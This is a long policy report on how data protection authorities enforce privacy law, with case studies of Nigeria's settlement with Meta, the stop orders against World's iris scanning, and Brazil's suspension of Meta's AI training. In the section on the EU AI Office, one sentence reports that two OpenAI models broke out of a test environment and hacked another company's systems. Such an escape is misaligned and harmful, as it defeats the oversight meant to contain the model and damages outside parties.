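Notifications are more useful for finding out what goes wrong. Half of the notifications the DPC received in 2025 arose from correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. In Luxembourg, too, human error still causes most data breaches, although hacking is increasing, according to Tageblatt's *Zahl der Beschwerden bei Datenschutzkommission stark angestiegen* (2026). An agent that answers customers' mail takes over the task in which clerks make this mistake, and it might make the mistake less often or far more often. An authority could start to find out by adding a question to its notification form about whether an agent sent the message.

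### What Europe's authorities told interviewers

Staff can explain things that totals don't show, such as which tasks an authority drops when it is short of people. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked staff about such things in 70 interviews at the data protection authorities of all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, it separately interviewed the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official who worked on complaints, investigations or sanctions.

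A large majority of interviewees described inadequate money and staff as a major obstacle to doing everything the GDPR requires. The most important finding for the oversight of agents is that complaints displace other work. The GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint within a reasonable time, including petty and repetitive ones. Many authorities therefore put complaints ahead of advice and awareness work, and some interviewees said their authority could not open investigations on its own initiative at all.

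This is a bad allocation for supervising agents, because authorities with limited capacity cut proactive investigations first, and only those investigations will find problems that customers can't see. A customer can complain about a wrong refund, but she won't know that the agent has access to every loan file or that a vendor abroad kept a copy of her message.

Interviewees also had trouble hiring. Private firms pay more, and authorities that recruit through general civil service competitions tend to attract generalists, who then have to learn on the job. Several interviewees had difficulty assessing the electronic evidence they had collected. Controllers rarely consulted authorities before starting high-risk processing, and interviewees were especially struck by the lack of knowledge among controllers developing AI systems.

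People who run public bodies nearly always want bigger budgets, so their word alone is weak evidence of a shortage. FRA reports its results as "some", "several" or "most" interviewees and did not analyse budgets or caseloads alongside the interviews. The interviewees' account of what work gets dropped is more convincing, because it is specific and not very flattering to them. FRA also found gaps in resources in 2010 and 2014, before the GDPR gave authorities more to do.

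The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, has since made the same complaint. It had 47 staff and a budget of €8.8 million in 2025, more than Kenya's ODPC has for the whole country. In *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report for 2025, the head of its secretariat says that staffing no longer matches its needs and that she should have asked for more people at the start.

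### Two authorities and most of the fines

European authorities imposed €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, but two countries imposed most of that. Ireland imposed €530.8 million and France €486.9 million, together 89 per cent of the total, according to the country figures that PPC Land took from the EDPB's report.

One Irish fine, of €530 million against TikTok for transferring European users' data to China, makes up 46 per cent of the European total. Ireland's other fines for the year came to €773,000. France issued 84 fines, averaging €5.8 million.

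All the other authorities together imposed about €128 million in fines. German authorities issued 499 of these, so their average fine can't have exceeded about €257,000. Which country looks strictest depends on whether one counts the fines or adds up their value, and neither figure shows how likely an ordinary bank or clinic is to be fined. Germany's 499 smaller fines may well be more relevant to that likelihood than one very large fine in Dublin.

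The total also measures the fines that authorities imposed, and McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that some of them are under appeal. Ireland has collected little so far, so companies could eventually pay much less than the total.

### Complaints written with AI

Complaints now take less effort to write, but authorities can read them no faster than before. The DPC's commissioners report that many of the complaints they received in 2025 involved AI, which added to both the number of complaints and the length and complexity of the documents. In *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026), they ask people to "submit something short and to the point". Brennan reports that about a quarter of the DPC's 295 staff handle complaints and that the yearly total was on course to pass 20,000.

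If those 74 or so people had handled all the new cases in 2025, each would have received about 218, or roughly one per working day. With 20,000 new cases, each would receive about 270. They are already falling behind, as the DPC received 581 more cases than it concluded in 2024 and 4,426 more in 2025. Matheson notes that the volume of cases has affected response times.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The 45 per cent increase the commissioners cite covers all new cases, including queries, while the number that went on to complaint-handling rose by 27 per cent. The DPC does not say how many complaints were written with AI. Complaints to Luxembourg's authority rose by 40 per cent in the same year, though not necessarily for the same reason.

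AI assistance can also help enforcement. A customer who suspects that an agent mishandled her data can now use AI to describe the problem in legal terms without paying a lawyer, and some of these complaints will reveal breaches that nobody would otherwise have reported. This raises the chance of detection in the deterrence formula, but only if staff can quickly pick out the serious complaints. If they have to work through every complaint, they have less time for inspections, and the chance of detection could fall overall.

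Kenya's ODPC has developed an AI chatbot to answer questions from the public, but it would be badly placed to handle a similar surge in complaints. It has about a third of the DPC's staff, and a 45 per cent rise would bring it more than 900 extra complaints a year. An authority can manage a surge more easily if the law lets it choose which complaints to pursue rather than requiring it to answer them all.

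### The EU AI Office

Rich jurisdictions also struggle to staff AI oversight. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so in the bank's case it would supervise the company that makes the agent's model, but not the bank.

In autumn 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. Its advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Hiring also took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The Office could employ only EU citizens and faced informal pressure to balance nationalities. It had no head for its safety unit and had not filled the post of lead scientific adviser almost a year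 after applications closed.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire faster. It had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can also pay above normal civil service rates and recruit from nearly any country. However, the institute has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on studying models.

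The AI Office's main enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Days earlier, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

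The Commission earlier gave a slightly higher figure, telling a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The two counts may cover different groups or different months. Both are well short of what some outsiders want. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff. Eight think tanks have since asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), which predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints in the meantime.

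The Office plans to grow, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the next round of hiring is for 53 people. For now, a team of about 40 is responsible for checking every large model on the European market. An authority in Nairobi or Jakarta is relying on that team if it hopes Brussels has already examined the model behind a local bank's agent.

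## Nigeria's case against Meta, from fine to settlement

Annual totals of fines don't show what happens to each fine after an authority announces it. In February 2025, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) fined Meta $32.8 million and ordered it to change how it handled Nigerians' data. Less than nine months later, the NDPC gave up both the fine and the orders. The case shows what can happen when a young authority penalizes a foreign technology company, though it did not involve AI agents.

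### From a petition to final orders

A Nigerian non-profit, the Personal Data Protection Awareness Initiative, petitioned the NDPC in 2023, complaining that Meta used people's data without their explicit consent to choose which ads they saw on Facebook and Instagram (behavioural advertising). The NDPC opened an investigation on 20 September 2023, about three months after Nigeria's data protection act became law. It exchanged letters with Meta and met the company's representatives several times over the next 17 months.

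The NDPC issued its Final Orders on 18 February 2025. It found that Meta had not obtained proper consent for behavioural advertising, had collected data about people who didn't use its platforms, and had sent Nigerians' data abroad without authorisation. Meta had also failed to file its compliance audit for 2022, according to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute* (2025).

The NDPC said over 60 million people were affected, so its $32.8 million "remedial fee" came to about 55 cents per person. The eight corrective orders that came with the fee were probably the bigger threat to Meta. They would have required the company to ask every Nigerian user for consent to behavioural advertising, and to stop sending data abroad until the NDPC approved.

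### The court challenge and the threat to leave

Eight days later, Meta asked the Federal High Court in Abuja to quash the orders. On 4 March Judge James Omotosho allowed Meta to seek judicial review but refused to suspend the orders in the meantime. Meta then argued that the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing, in breach of the constitution.

The NDPC first defended itself on procedural grounds. It asked the court to strike out the suit, arguing that Meta had broken the rules for judicial review and that the court lacked jurisdiction (Akintaro, 2025, *NDPC urges Court to dismiss Meta's suit*). Meta applied to amend its papers. After a hearing in July, the judge set 3 October for a ruling on the NDPC's objection and Meta's application. By then the case had been in court for seven months, and the judge had not yet considered whether Meta had broken data protection law.

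Meta warned in court papers that it might have to "effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram for Nigerians to reduce the risk of enforcement (quoted in Dawn, 2025). Press reports linked the threat to a separate $220 million penalty from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which a tribunal had upheld a week earlier. But that case was mainly about WhatsApp's privacy policy, and the threat didn't mention WhatsApp. Meta's spokesperson also named the NDPC's decision when defending Facebook and Instagram. The NDPC's orders therefore seem to have worried Meta at least as much as the much larger penalty.

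The FCCPC called the threat "blackmail" and said Meta had never threatened to leave Texas, India, South Korea, France or Australia after sanctions there. It also pointed to the $1.3 billion the EU had asked Meta to pay, Nairametrics (2025) reported. That is about 40 times the NDPC's fee.

The two sides settled before the judge gave his ruling. On 3 October they told him they had exchanged draft terms, and he said the court encouraged settlement, according to Channels TV (2025). They signed an agreement on 30 October. On 3 November he adopted it as a consent judgment, which has the force of a court order but does not decide who was right.

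### What the settlement kept

The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies of the agreement and the judgment and compared them with the Final Orders. Its April 2026 report, republished as allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta*, is the source for most of this comparison:

| Subject | Final Orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
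| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural advertising | Immediately seek "express, specific and unambiguous consent" | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Impact assessment | Assess how Meta's algorithms amplify data processing, including the effects on human rights and democracy in Nigeria | Meet the act's requirements for impact assessments |
| Transfers abroad | Stop transfers that the NDPC has not approved | Have safeguards for transfers |
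| Non-users' data | Stop collecting it from users | No specific term |
| Privacy policy | Update it immediately with expert opinion on the risks of profiling | A general duty to process data transparently |
| Nigerian users and businesses | Give them opportunities similar to those in Europe and the US | No term |
| Money | Pay $32.8 million | Pay the NDPC's lawyers |

Meta promised only to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its data protection measures. It also agreed to lawful processing, impact assessments and safeguards for transfers, but Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told the newspaper that the act already required these.

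The change in wording also makes the terms harder to enforce. An inspector can open Facebook in Lagos and see whether it asks for consent before showing behavioural ads, but it takes a legal judgment to decide whether Meta has "an appropriate lawful basis". That was one of the main questions in the original dispute.

The NDPC also released Meta from all claims related to the case, and neither side admitted liability. The NDPC can still act on future breaches, but it promised not to start new proceedings or issue new orders about "the Matters", which the agreement defines by reference to Meta's lawsuit. If Meta continues the same advertising practice, its lawyers could argue that the practice is part of the old dispute. The NDPC could reply that each new use of data is a new breach. It has since insisted that the settlement does not limit its statutory powers, according to allAfrica's *NDPC,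 Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026), but a court might have to decide whether the settlement covers the continued practice.

### Whether Meta paid

Under the terms that Premium Times reviewed, Meta would pay only the NDPC's legal fees, directly to the lawyers. After reports that the NDPC had waived the fine, its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, told BusinessDay that the commission had only reduced it. He said Meta paid part of the money to the government and the rest went to joint projects. The NDPC did not disclose the amount.

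That is hard to reconcile with an agreement that set aside the Final Orders and released Meta from all "debts, costs, liabilities" connected with them. A payment under a separate arrangement is possible, and a treasury receipt would prove it. Without a receipt or even an amount, the reasonable conclusion is that the NDPC waived the fee.

News coverage probably gave many readers the opposite impression. Arise News' *Meta Agrees $32.8m Settlement with Nigeria Over Data Privacy Breach* reported that Meta had agreed to pay the full sum. Africanews presented the coming settlement as a sign of Nigeria's assertiveness and listed the NDPC's orders as if they would still apply afterward. PPC Land described $32.8 million as the "settlement amount". The agreement did not stay secret for long, as the legal news site DNL Legal and Style offered a certified copy for download, apparently months before the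 Premium Times report.

A table of African data protection fines compiled from headlines would have listed $32.8 million and eight corrective orders for Nigeria. A useful table needs separate columns for what an authority imposed, what survived in court and what the authority collected, and someone has to update them for years. It should also record whether the orders are still in force, because a company can pay a fine without changing what it does.

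### The $220 million penalty

The FCCPC imposed its penalty in July 2024, after what it describes as a 38-month joint investigation with the NDPC. The investigators examined whether WhatsApp had forced its 2021 privacy policy on Nigerians and whether it had protected their data less well than Europeans', according to JURIST's *Nigeria consumer protection agency fines Meta $220M for data privacy violations*. The FCCPC relied on competition and consumer law as well as the data protection rules that preceded the 2023 act.

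Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal and lost on nearly every point in April 2025. The tribunal found that Meta had received a fair hearing and that the FCCPC could act on privacy, according to the FCCPC (2025). It set aside one of the FCCPC's orders for lack of a sufficient legal basis. It gave Meta 60 days to pay the $220 million, plus $35,000 for the investigation, Nairametrics (2025) reported.

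WhatsApp said it would appeal and ask for a stay (Adigun, 2025, *WhatsApp moves to stay Tribunal's ruling, appeals FCCPC's $220 million fine*). Two months after the deadline, the FCCPC told Techpoint Africa that it had no update, and Meta's services were still running (*Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*). In September 2026, about 15 months after the deadline, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (Africa Intelligence, 2026). Meta had almost certainly not paid the full penalty by then, and there is no public confirmation that it had paid any.

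News reports often add these two penalties to a third, from Nigeria's advertising regulator, for a total of $290 million. Media Foundation for West Africa's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for ‘violations’* attributes the whole sum to the tribunal, which dealt only with the $220 million.

| Regulator | Penalty announced | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCCPC | $220 million | Upheld in April 2025, under negotiation in September 2026 |
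| NDPC | $32.8 million | Waived in the settlement of October 2025 |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira (about $37 million) | Voided by a court in June 2026 |

In the advertising case, the Federal High Court in Lagos found that the regulator had exceeded its powers and had denied Facebook's Nigerian company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. Apart from the unspecified payment that the NDPC describes, Nigeria has no confirmed income from the $290 million.

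### The NDPC's defence and its critics

The NDPC says it prefers fixing problems to collecting fines. A week before the settlement talks became public, its head, Vincent Olatunji, said, "We are not necessarily being punitive" (Dogo, 2025, *Why we fined Meta, Facebook, Instagram operators*). Dosekun later said the aim was "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses" while making sure they respect people's privacy.

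The NDPC can point to some results. It ran privacy awareness campaigns with Meta on Facebook in early 2026 and worked with the company on translating the data protection act into local languages. In June the NDPC launched a two-year programme that it says Meta committed to support as part of the settlement. The programme covers research, public awareness, and training for companies' data protection officers and for the private firms that the NDPC licenses to audit companies.

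If the training is good, it could improve compliance at thousands of Nigerian companies, which a consent prompt on Facebook would not do. But it does little to change the practices the NDPC had investigated. It also gives the NDPC a reason to stay on good terms with a company it supervises, since Meta supports part of the NDPC's work.

Tracy Keshi, of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, said large companies could learn from the deal that they can negotiate their way around penalties, but she saw some value in the NDPC's ability to obtain commitments from a company of Meta's size. Ndatse saw no strong evidence that Meta had changed how it treats Nigerians' data. He attributed the consent options Nigerians do have to Meta's global settings, which have been shaped by stricter rules elsewhere.

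On 16 December 2025 the Data Privacy Lawyers Association of Nigeria sued Meta and the NDPC to overturn the consent judgment, according to DNL Legal and Style's *DPLAN Sues Meta, NDPC Over $32.8m Consent Judgment*. The association argued that a statutory fine is public revenue, which the NDPC has no power to give away, and that nobody had consulted the 60 million people affected. It also alleged collusion to avoid a ruling that might have upheld the sanctions.

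The ruling due in October could have ended Meta's suit and left the sanctions standing, but it would not have decided whether Meta had broken the law. If a court accepted the argument about public revenue, any Nigerian regulator would find it harder to settle. The association also asked the court to suspend the judgment, but Meta's lawyers declined to accept the papers, according to Lawyard's *Data Privacy Lawyers Move to Halt Meta–NDPC Consent Judgment*. The court scheduled a hearing for February 2026. The NDPC was still carrying out the settlement in June.

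### What private claimants won

Olumide Babalola, the association's lead counsel, wrote that many people had expected the NDPC's case to produce a landmark African judgment on data protection. He later obtained a ruling on some of the same questions without the NDPC. In January 2026, a Lagos court awarded his client Femi Falana, a human rights lawyer, $25,000 from Meta in a case about invasion of privacy and misinformation (Techpoint Africa, *Experts raise concerns over Nigerian court’s $25,000 ruling against Meta*).

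In September, another Lagos judge ruled for a non-profit and five individuals whom Babalola also represented. The judge held that these users' acceptance of Facebook's terms of service did not give Meta a lawful basis for profiling them for ads, and that Meta's transfers of their data abroad were unauthorised. The judge ordered Meta to stop processing the applicants' data unlawfully and to prove within eight weeks, by 20 November, that its Nigerian operations complied with the act. These details are from Rijo (2026), *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*.

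The claimants got a judgment 254 days after filing, while the NDPC spent 17 months investigating and eight more in dispute without getting one. But the claimants had asked for $200 million and received $100,000, and Meta can appeal. The proof of compliance is an affidavit from Meta, so somebody still has to check it.

Private claims also depend heavily on evidence. In the same month, a court in Delta State dismissed a $25 million claim against Meta because the applicant had not shown that the company misused her data (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). An individual can rarely see what happens on a company's servers, whereas an authority can demand records. When the NDPC set aside its Final Orders, it also withdrew official findings that later claimants might have used.

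### Why the NDPC settled

Legal costs probably played some part in the NDPC's decision to settle. It had hired a Senior Advocate, one of Nigeria's most senior barristers, and a win would have led to appeals. It could also see that the FCCPC had won in April and still had not received any money. But the NDPC settled on the day the judge was due to rule on its objection to Meta's suit. If the judge had accepted the objection, the suit would have failed, the orders would have stood, at least until an appeal, and the NDPC might have avoided most of the expense.

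Fear of Meta's exit is harder to assess as a reason for the settlement. Nobody at the NDPC has publicly cited it, and the threat looked weaker in October than in May, because Meta had stayed after the FCCPC's deadline passed. Techpoint Africa notes that Meta had made similar threats elsewhere without following through. An authority might still have settled to avoid even a small risk of exit, since it would have taken much of the blame if millions of people and the businesses that sell to them had lost Facebook.

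The NDPC may also have doubted its own procedure. Meta's fair-hearing argument failed against the FCCPC but later succeeded against the advertising regulator, so it could have succeeded against the NDPC too. Some of the Final Orders were ambitious, such as the one on equal opportunities with Europe and the US, and a court might well have struck them out. Techeconomy's *See Reasons Meta Lists 22 Grounds for Overturning FCCPC’s $220 Million Penalty* reports that Meta had attacked the FCCPC's directives as vague and technically unfeasible. But the tribunal in the FCCPC case removed one order and kept nearly everything else, so the risk of losing some orders does not explain why the NDPC gave up all eight.

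A preference for remediation doesn't fully explain the settlement either. An authority that cared more about conduct than money would probably waive the fee in exchange for a firm commitment on consent or transfers. The NDPC waived the fee but also accepted weaker commitments. It may have valued the awareness programme more than the orders, or it may have had little bargaining power left. The public record is consistent with a mixture of these reasons and does not show which mattered most.

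The NDPC's case shows that a long investigation and a large fine can leave almost nothing enforceable, but one case can't show how often this happens. The closest comparison is the FCCPC's case, which involved the same company and some of the same complaints. The FCCPC continued its case and won, but it also ended up in settlement talks. This suggests that Meta's ability to keep litigating mattered more than any weakness specific to the NDPC, though the two cases aren't independent, because the NDPC helped investigate both.

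### A dispute with an agent vendor

If a bank's AI agent mishandles customers' data, the authority can usually act against the bank, which is the controller and cannot easily leave the country. Nigeria had no such local company to act against in the Meta case, because Meta dealt with its users directly. Rijo reports that in the Lagos suit, Meta pointed out that it is a Delaware company and had not advertised an office at the Lagos address the claimants gave for it.

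The authority loses this advantage when the vendor is itself a controller, for example because it retrains a model on the bank's customer messages. A vendor with few customers in a small market would lose little by leaving, so its threat to leave may be more believable than Meta's. But its departure would do less harm if the bank could switch to a rival's agent, so the authority would be in a stronger position if the bank had a tested plan for replacing its vendor before any dispute began.

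Settling may still be the best option for a small authority, which might get more by trading away a fine it is unlikely to collect. In the retraining example, it could waive the whole fine if the vendor agreed to stop using the messages by a fixed date, delete its copies and let an outside expert check the settings and logs. If the vendor promised only its "best endeavours", the authority could not check whether it had kept the promise.

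Vendors change their agents often, so a broad release that promises not to reopen "the matters" could prevent the authority from acting when an update brings back the same practice. Limiting the release to what the vendor did before signing would avoid that problem.

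## Orders to stop: the World iris-scanning cases and Brazil's order to Meta

Some authorities have used stop orders instead of fines. The best-documented orders concern World, known until 2024 as Worldcoin, which gives people a digital credential to prove they are human. To get one, a person looks into a metal ball called the Orb, which photographs the face and irises. In many countries, World paid people for this in its own cryptocurrency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and the company Tools for Humanity runs it.

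World offered much the same product everywhere, so its cases allow a comparison between authorities that fines on different companies rarely do.

### One product, seven authorities

| Authority | Main legal grounds | Time taken | What it ordered | Did World obey? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya: ODPC, then the High Court | Invalid consent, no adequate impact assessment, unauthorised transfers | 2 months from first letter to first order; 20 months from lawsuit to judgment | Restrict processing (2022), cease (2023), delete within seven days (2025) | Paused, then resumed in 2022; stopped scanning in 2023; ODPC confirmed deletion in 2026 |
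| Brazil: ANPD | Payment distorts consent; people could not get their data deleted | 10 weeks | Stop paying for scans | Paused its operations after losing an appeal |
| Thailand: PDPC | Payment distorts consent; possible undeclared purpose | 6 months | Stop scanning, delete 1.2 million people's records | Deletion unclear |
| Philippines: NPC | Undue influence, unclear notices, unnecessary collection | Order in October 2025; start of inquiry unclear | Cease all processing | Unclear |
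| Colombia: SIC | No informed consent | 13 months from charges to order | Close permanently, delete all sensitive data | Contested the order and lost; deletion unclear |
| Spain: AEPD | Poor information, minors' data, no way to withdraw consent | Emergency order in March 2024 | Stop collecting for up to three months | Stopped after a court refused to suspend the order |
| Bavaria: state authority | No sufficient legal basis for storing some iris data | More than a year | Delete some data and offer users a proper way to delete theirs | Appealed |

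How quickly each authority acted probably depended on the type of order it issued. Brazil and Spain used interim measures, which don't require a finished investigation, while Colombia and Bavaria issued full decisions. The authorities' wealth doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Bavaria's authority, which is the lead authority on World for the whole EU, took far longer than Brazil's.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, opened its inspection of World on 11 November 2024 and suspended the company's payments for iris scans on 23 January 2025. The dates come from *Voto 11*, an ANPD director's opinion on World's appeal. World asked for 45 more days to change its app. The ANPD refused because the company could postpone bookings, and World announced a voluntary pause, according to the crypto news site BitNotícias. The order didn't ban scanning, so World could have continued with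 unpaid volunteers. Its decision to pause suggests that few people would have come without the money.

World later asked to resume in a changed format. The ANPD rejected the request for insufficient information and called for a technical analysis (ANPD's *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, 2025). The board upheld the ban on payments again in August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*).

Colombia's regulator ordered World to close when it had nearly two million registered users there, less than two months after it had opened its largest shop in Bogotá (Biometric Update, *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*). The regulator had brought charges in August 2024, two months after World launched in the country, so most of those users signed up while the case was pending. The regulator had confirmed the closure by July 2026 (Moss, 2026, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent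 Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*).

Thailand's authority inspected a scanning site in May 2025 and issued its order on 24 November, according to Digital Policy Alert. It objected to the payments and to the system's refusal to scan anyone twice, which suggested that World was identifying individuals and not only checking that they were human. The authority had only ordered the deletion of 1.2 million biometric records, although The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records* (2025) gives the impression that they were already gone. Thai investigators link the companies behind the scheme to a memorandum that the ministry that announced the order had signed with a foreign fund, according to the Department of Special Investigation's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026).

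The seven cases aren't independent tests. The Philippine authority cited the actions in Kenya and Hong Kong in its own order, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines privacy authority orders halt to World biometrics processing*, and Thailand's cited five other countries. Citing other authorities' actions can save a small authority a lot of work when a product is the same everywhere. But we also know about these cases because World is famous. The table would omit an authority that looked at World and did nothing, or one whose order against an obscure company had no effect, so it can't give a success rate for stop orders.

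None of the orders ended World's business. In October 2026 the company was selling banks tools to verify that customers are human and to check AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

### Kenya's early letters

Kenya's ODPC dealt with World the longest but achieved very little in the first 15 months. World began collecting data in Kenya on 31 May 2021, and the ODPC noticed about a year later, according to The Standard's *Worldcoin began collecting data in Kenya in 2021, commission reveals* (2023). The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) sets out the letters that followed.

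In April 2022 the ODPC asked Tools for Humanity for its legal basis for processing data. The company sent an impact assessment in June. The ODPC found the assessment unclear on several points, including the company's contracts and people's consent to data transfers abroad. On 23 June it told the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until it showed a legal basis, whichever came later. The company stopped Orb sign-ups in July but kept its app running, and called the 60-day delay disproportionate.

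On 14 September 2022, the company's lawyers emailed the ODPC to say their clients would resume processing despite the directive. The ODPC's certificate registering the company's German arm as a data controller is dated the next day. The ODPC registered the American parent in April 2023, and six weeks later it ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data.

Perhaps different staff handled the registration and the investigation. Either way, World could tell the public that it was registered while it was ignoring the ODPC's instructions. A registration system that doesn't check for open investigations can weaken an authority's orders.

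In the summer of 2023, crowds queued at a Nairobi conference centre for iris scans that earned each person 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings, or $45. Kenya's data commissioner told members of parliament that her office had not known about the scanning there until it became public, according to Nation.Africa's *You've failed Kenyans, MPs tell Data Commissioner Immaculate Kassait over Worldcoin saga*. IAPP's *Worldcoin case a watershed moment for data protection in Kenya* reports that the government then halted new sign-ups in less than 48 hours. The Orbs, World's scanning devices, had been just as visible to inspectors in malls the year before, but the interior ministry was now involved.

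The ODPC cancelled the registrations on 5 September and served an enforcement notice the following day. It also asked a court to make the companies preserve the data as evidence. In January 2024 Justice Kanyi Kimondo agreed, but he criticised the ODPC's "laxity" and called its late cancellation a "poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence" (High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024)). He found that the data were by then beyond the ODPC's reach. The company had written that the iris codes were in the United States and the images in Italy or South Africa.

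According to *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026), police sent the file from their criminal inquiry to the director of public prosecutions, who ordered it closed, which allowed World to resume.

### The lawsuit by the Katiba Institute and others

The order to delete came from a lawsuit that the ODPC did not bring. In August 2023 the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law group, went to the High Court with the Law Society of Kenya and three other organisations. They could not complain to the ODPC because Kenya's Act lets only "data subjects", the people whose data are at stake, lodge complaints. World argued that they should have gone to the ODPC first. The ODPC sided with the organisations, and Justice Roselyne Aburili held that people do not have to try a remedy that isn't open to them before going to court.

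World also objected, late in the case, that nobody had served it with papers abroad. The judge rejected the objection because World's agents and lawyers in Kenya had accepted the papers and argued the case for months. A vendor with no agents or lawyers in the country could raise the same objection at the start and might well succeed.

World maintained that participation was voluntary and informed and that it had submitted an impact assessment. On 5 May 2025 the judge found against it on nearly every point. She ruled that people had not consented freely because World was offering them tokens, and that a single consent form covered several purposes, including training AI models on their iris images. She found no adequate impact assessment and no evidence that the transfers abroad met the Act's requirements. She barred World from further collection on those terms and gave it seven days to erase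 the biometric data under the ODPC's supervision.

This went further than the ODPC had. Its 2023 enforcement notice mainly required World to simplify its consent process, stop its operators from handling users' phones and get explicit consent for transfers. World could have met all of those demands and kept the data.

Still, the organisations relied heavily on the authority. The judge said she was persuaded by the ODPC's "detailed account and supporting evidence", which was mostly the correspondence from 2022 and 2023. So even an order that a company ignores can be useful later, if the authority keeps good records. The lawsuit took 20 months, and the judge left each side to pay its own costs. Groups that win on those terms need outside funding to sue again, and they will probably choose cases as prominent as this one.

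### Whether the data are gone

The seven days ended on 12 May 2025. The ODPC confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months later. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the confirmation followed a "comprehensive compliance audit" but doesn't describe the audit. The ODPC did not disclose how much data was involved, according to CIO Africa's *Kenya Confirms Deletion Of Worldcoin Biometric Data*. There is no public account of who carried out the audit, which servers they examined or whether they looked at backups.

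After the judgment, the government told members of parliament that World had sworn an affidavit saying it had deleted the data in 2023, and officials promised to verify this independently (Biometric Update's *Kenyan MPs want proof of biometric data deletion claim by World*). But a court had frozen the data in August 2023, and on 1 September World's chief legal officer was still telling the ODPC where they were stored. In January 2024 Justice Kimondo ordered World to preserve the data, evidently believing they still existed.

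If World deleted everything in the last four months of 2023, it probably did so while a court order forbade deletion, and then let the judge rule on data that no longer existed. The affidavit may also have covered only some of the data, such as the images but not the codes computed from them. Publishing the affidavit and the audit would help settle this.

In the notice, the ODPC confirmed that "the data controller", Tools for Humanity, had deleted the data. But according to the company's 2023 letter, a separate body, the Worldcoin Foundation, held the iris codes and the images. The ODPC may have checked the foundation as well, but its published confirmation doesn't cover it. Deleting images also doesn't undo any training already done with them.

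The Katiba Institute welcomed the outcome and commended the ODPC for ensuring full compliance. Its praise is some evidence of compliance because it had fought World for over two years, but it also had an interest in announcing a victory. Outsiders can conclude only that the ODPC says it is satisfied. Deletion orders generally have this weakness when the data sit on a foreign company's servers.

### Brazil's order to Meta

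Brazil's ANPD had issued a stop order to Meta, a much larger company, six months before it acted on World. A new privacy policy that took effect in June 2024 let Meta train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts and photos. On 2 July the ANPD suspended that part of the policy and the training it covered, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply.

The ANPD gave four grounds for its order: Meta appeared to lack a valid legal basis, had not explained the change clearly, had made it too hard for people to object, and was using children's and teenagers' data without proper safeguards. These findings were preliminary, but the ANPD said it was justified in acting on them because of the risk of harm that would be hard to repair. Training a model on people's posts can cause such harm, because one person's posts are hard to remove from the model afterward.

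Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, got a few more days to comply, and switched off its generative AI features in Brazil in mid-July. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps and offer a simpler objection form, including for people without accounts. It also had to keep data from under-18s' accounts out of training until the ANPD finished its inquiry. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil in October 2024.

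The order delayed the training by about two months and got people better notices and an easier way to refuse. Many privacy advocates wanted Meta to ask permission first, but the order didn't achieve that. Anyone in Brazil with an account could check the notices and the opt-out form. Checking whether Meta stopped training in July, or has kept teenagers' posts out since, would require records inside the company.

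Meta probably complied because it was about to launch a product in one of its largest markets and needed the ANPD's cooperation. The daily fine was too small to explain the decision, since a full year of it would have cost about $3.3 million.

### Why a stop order can beat a fine

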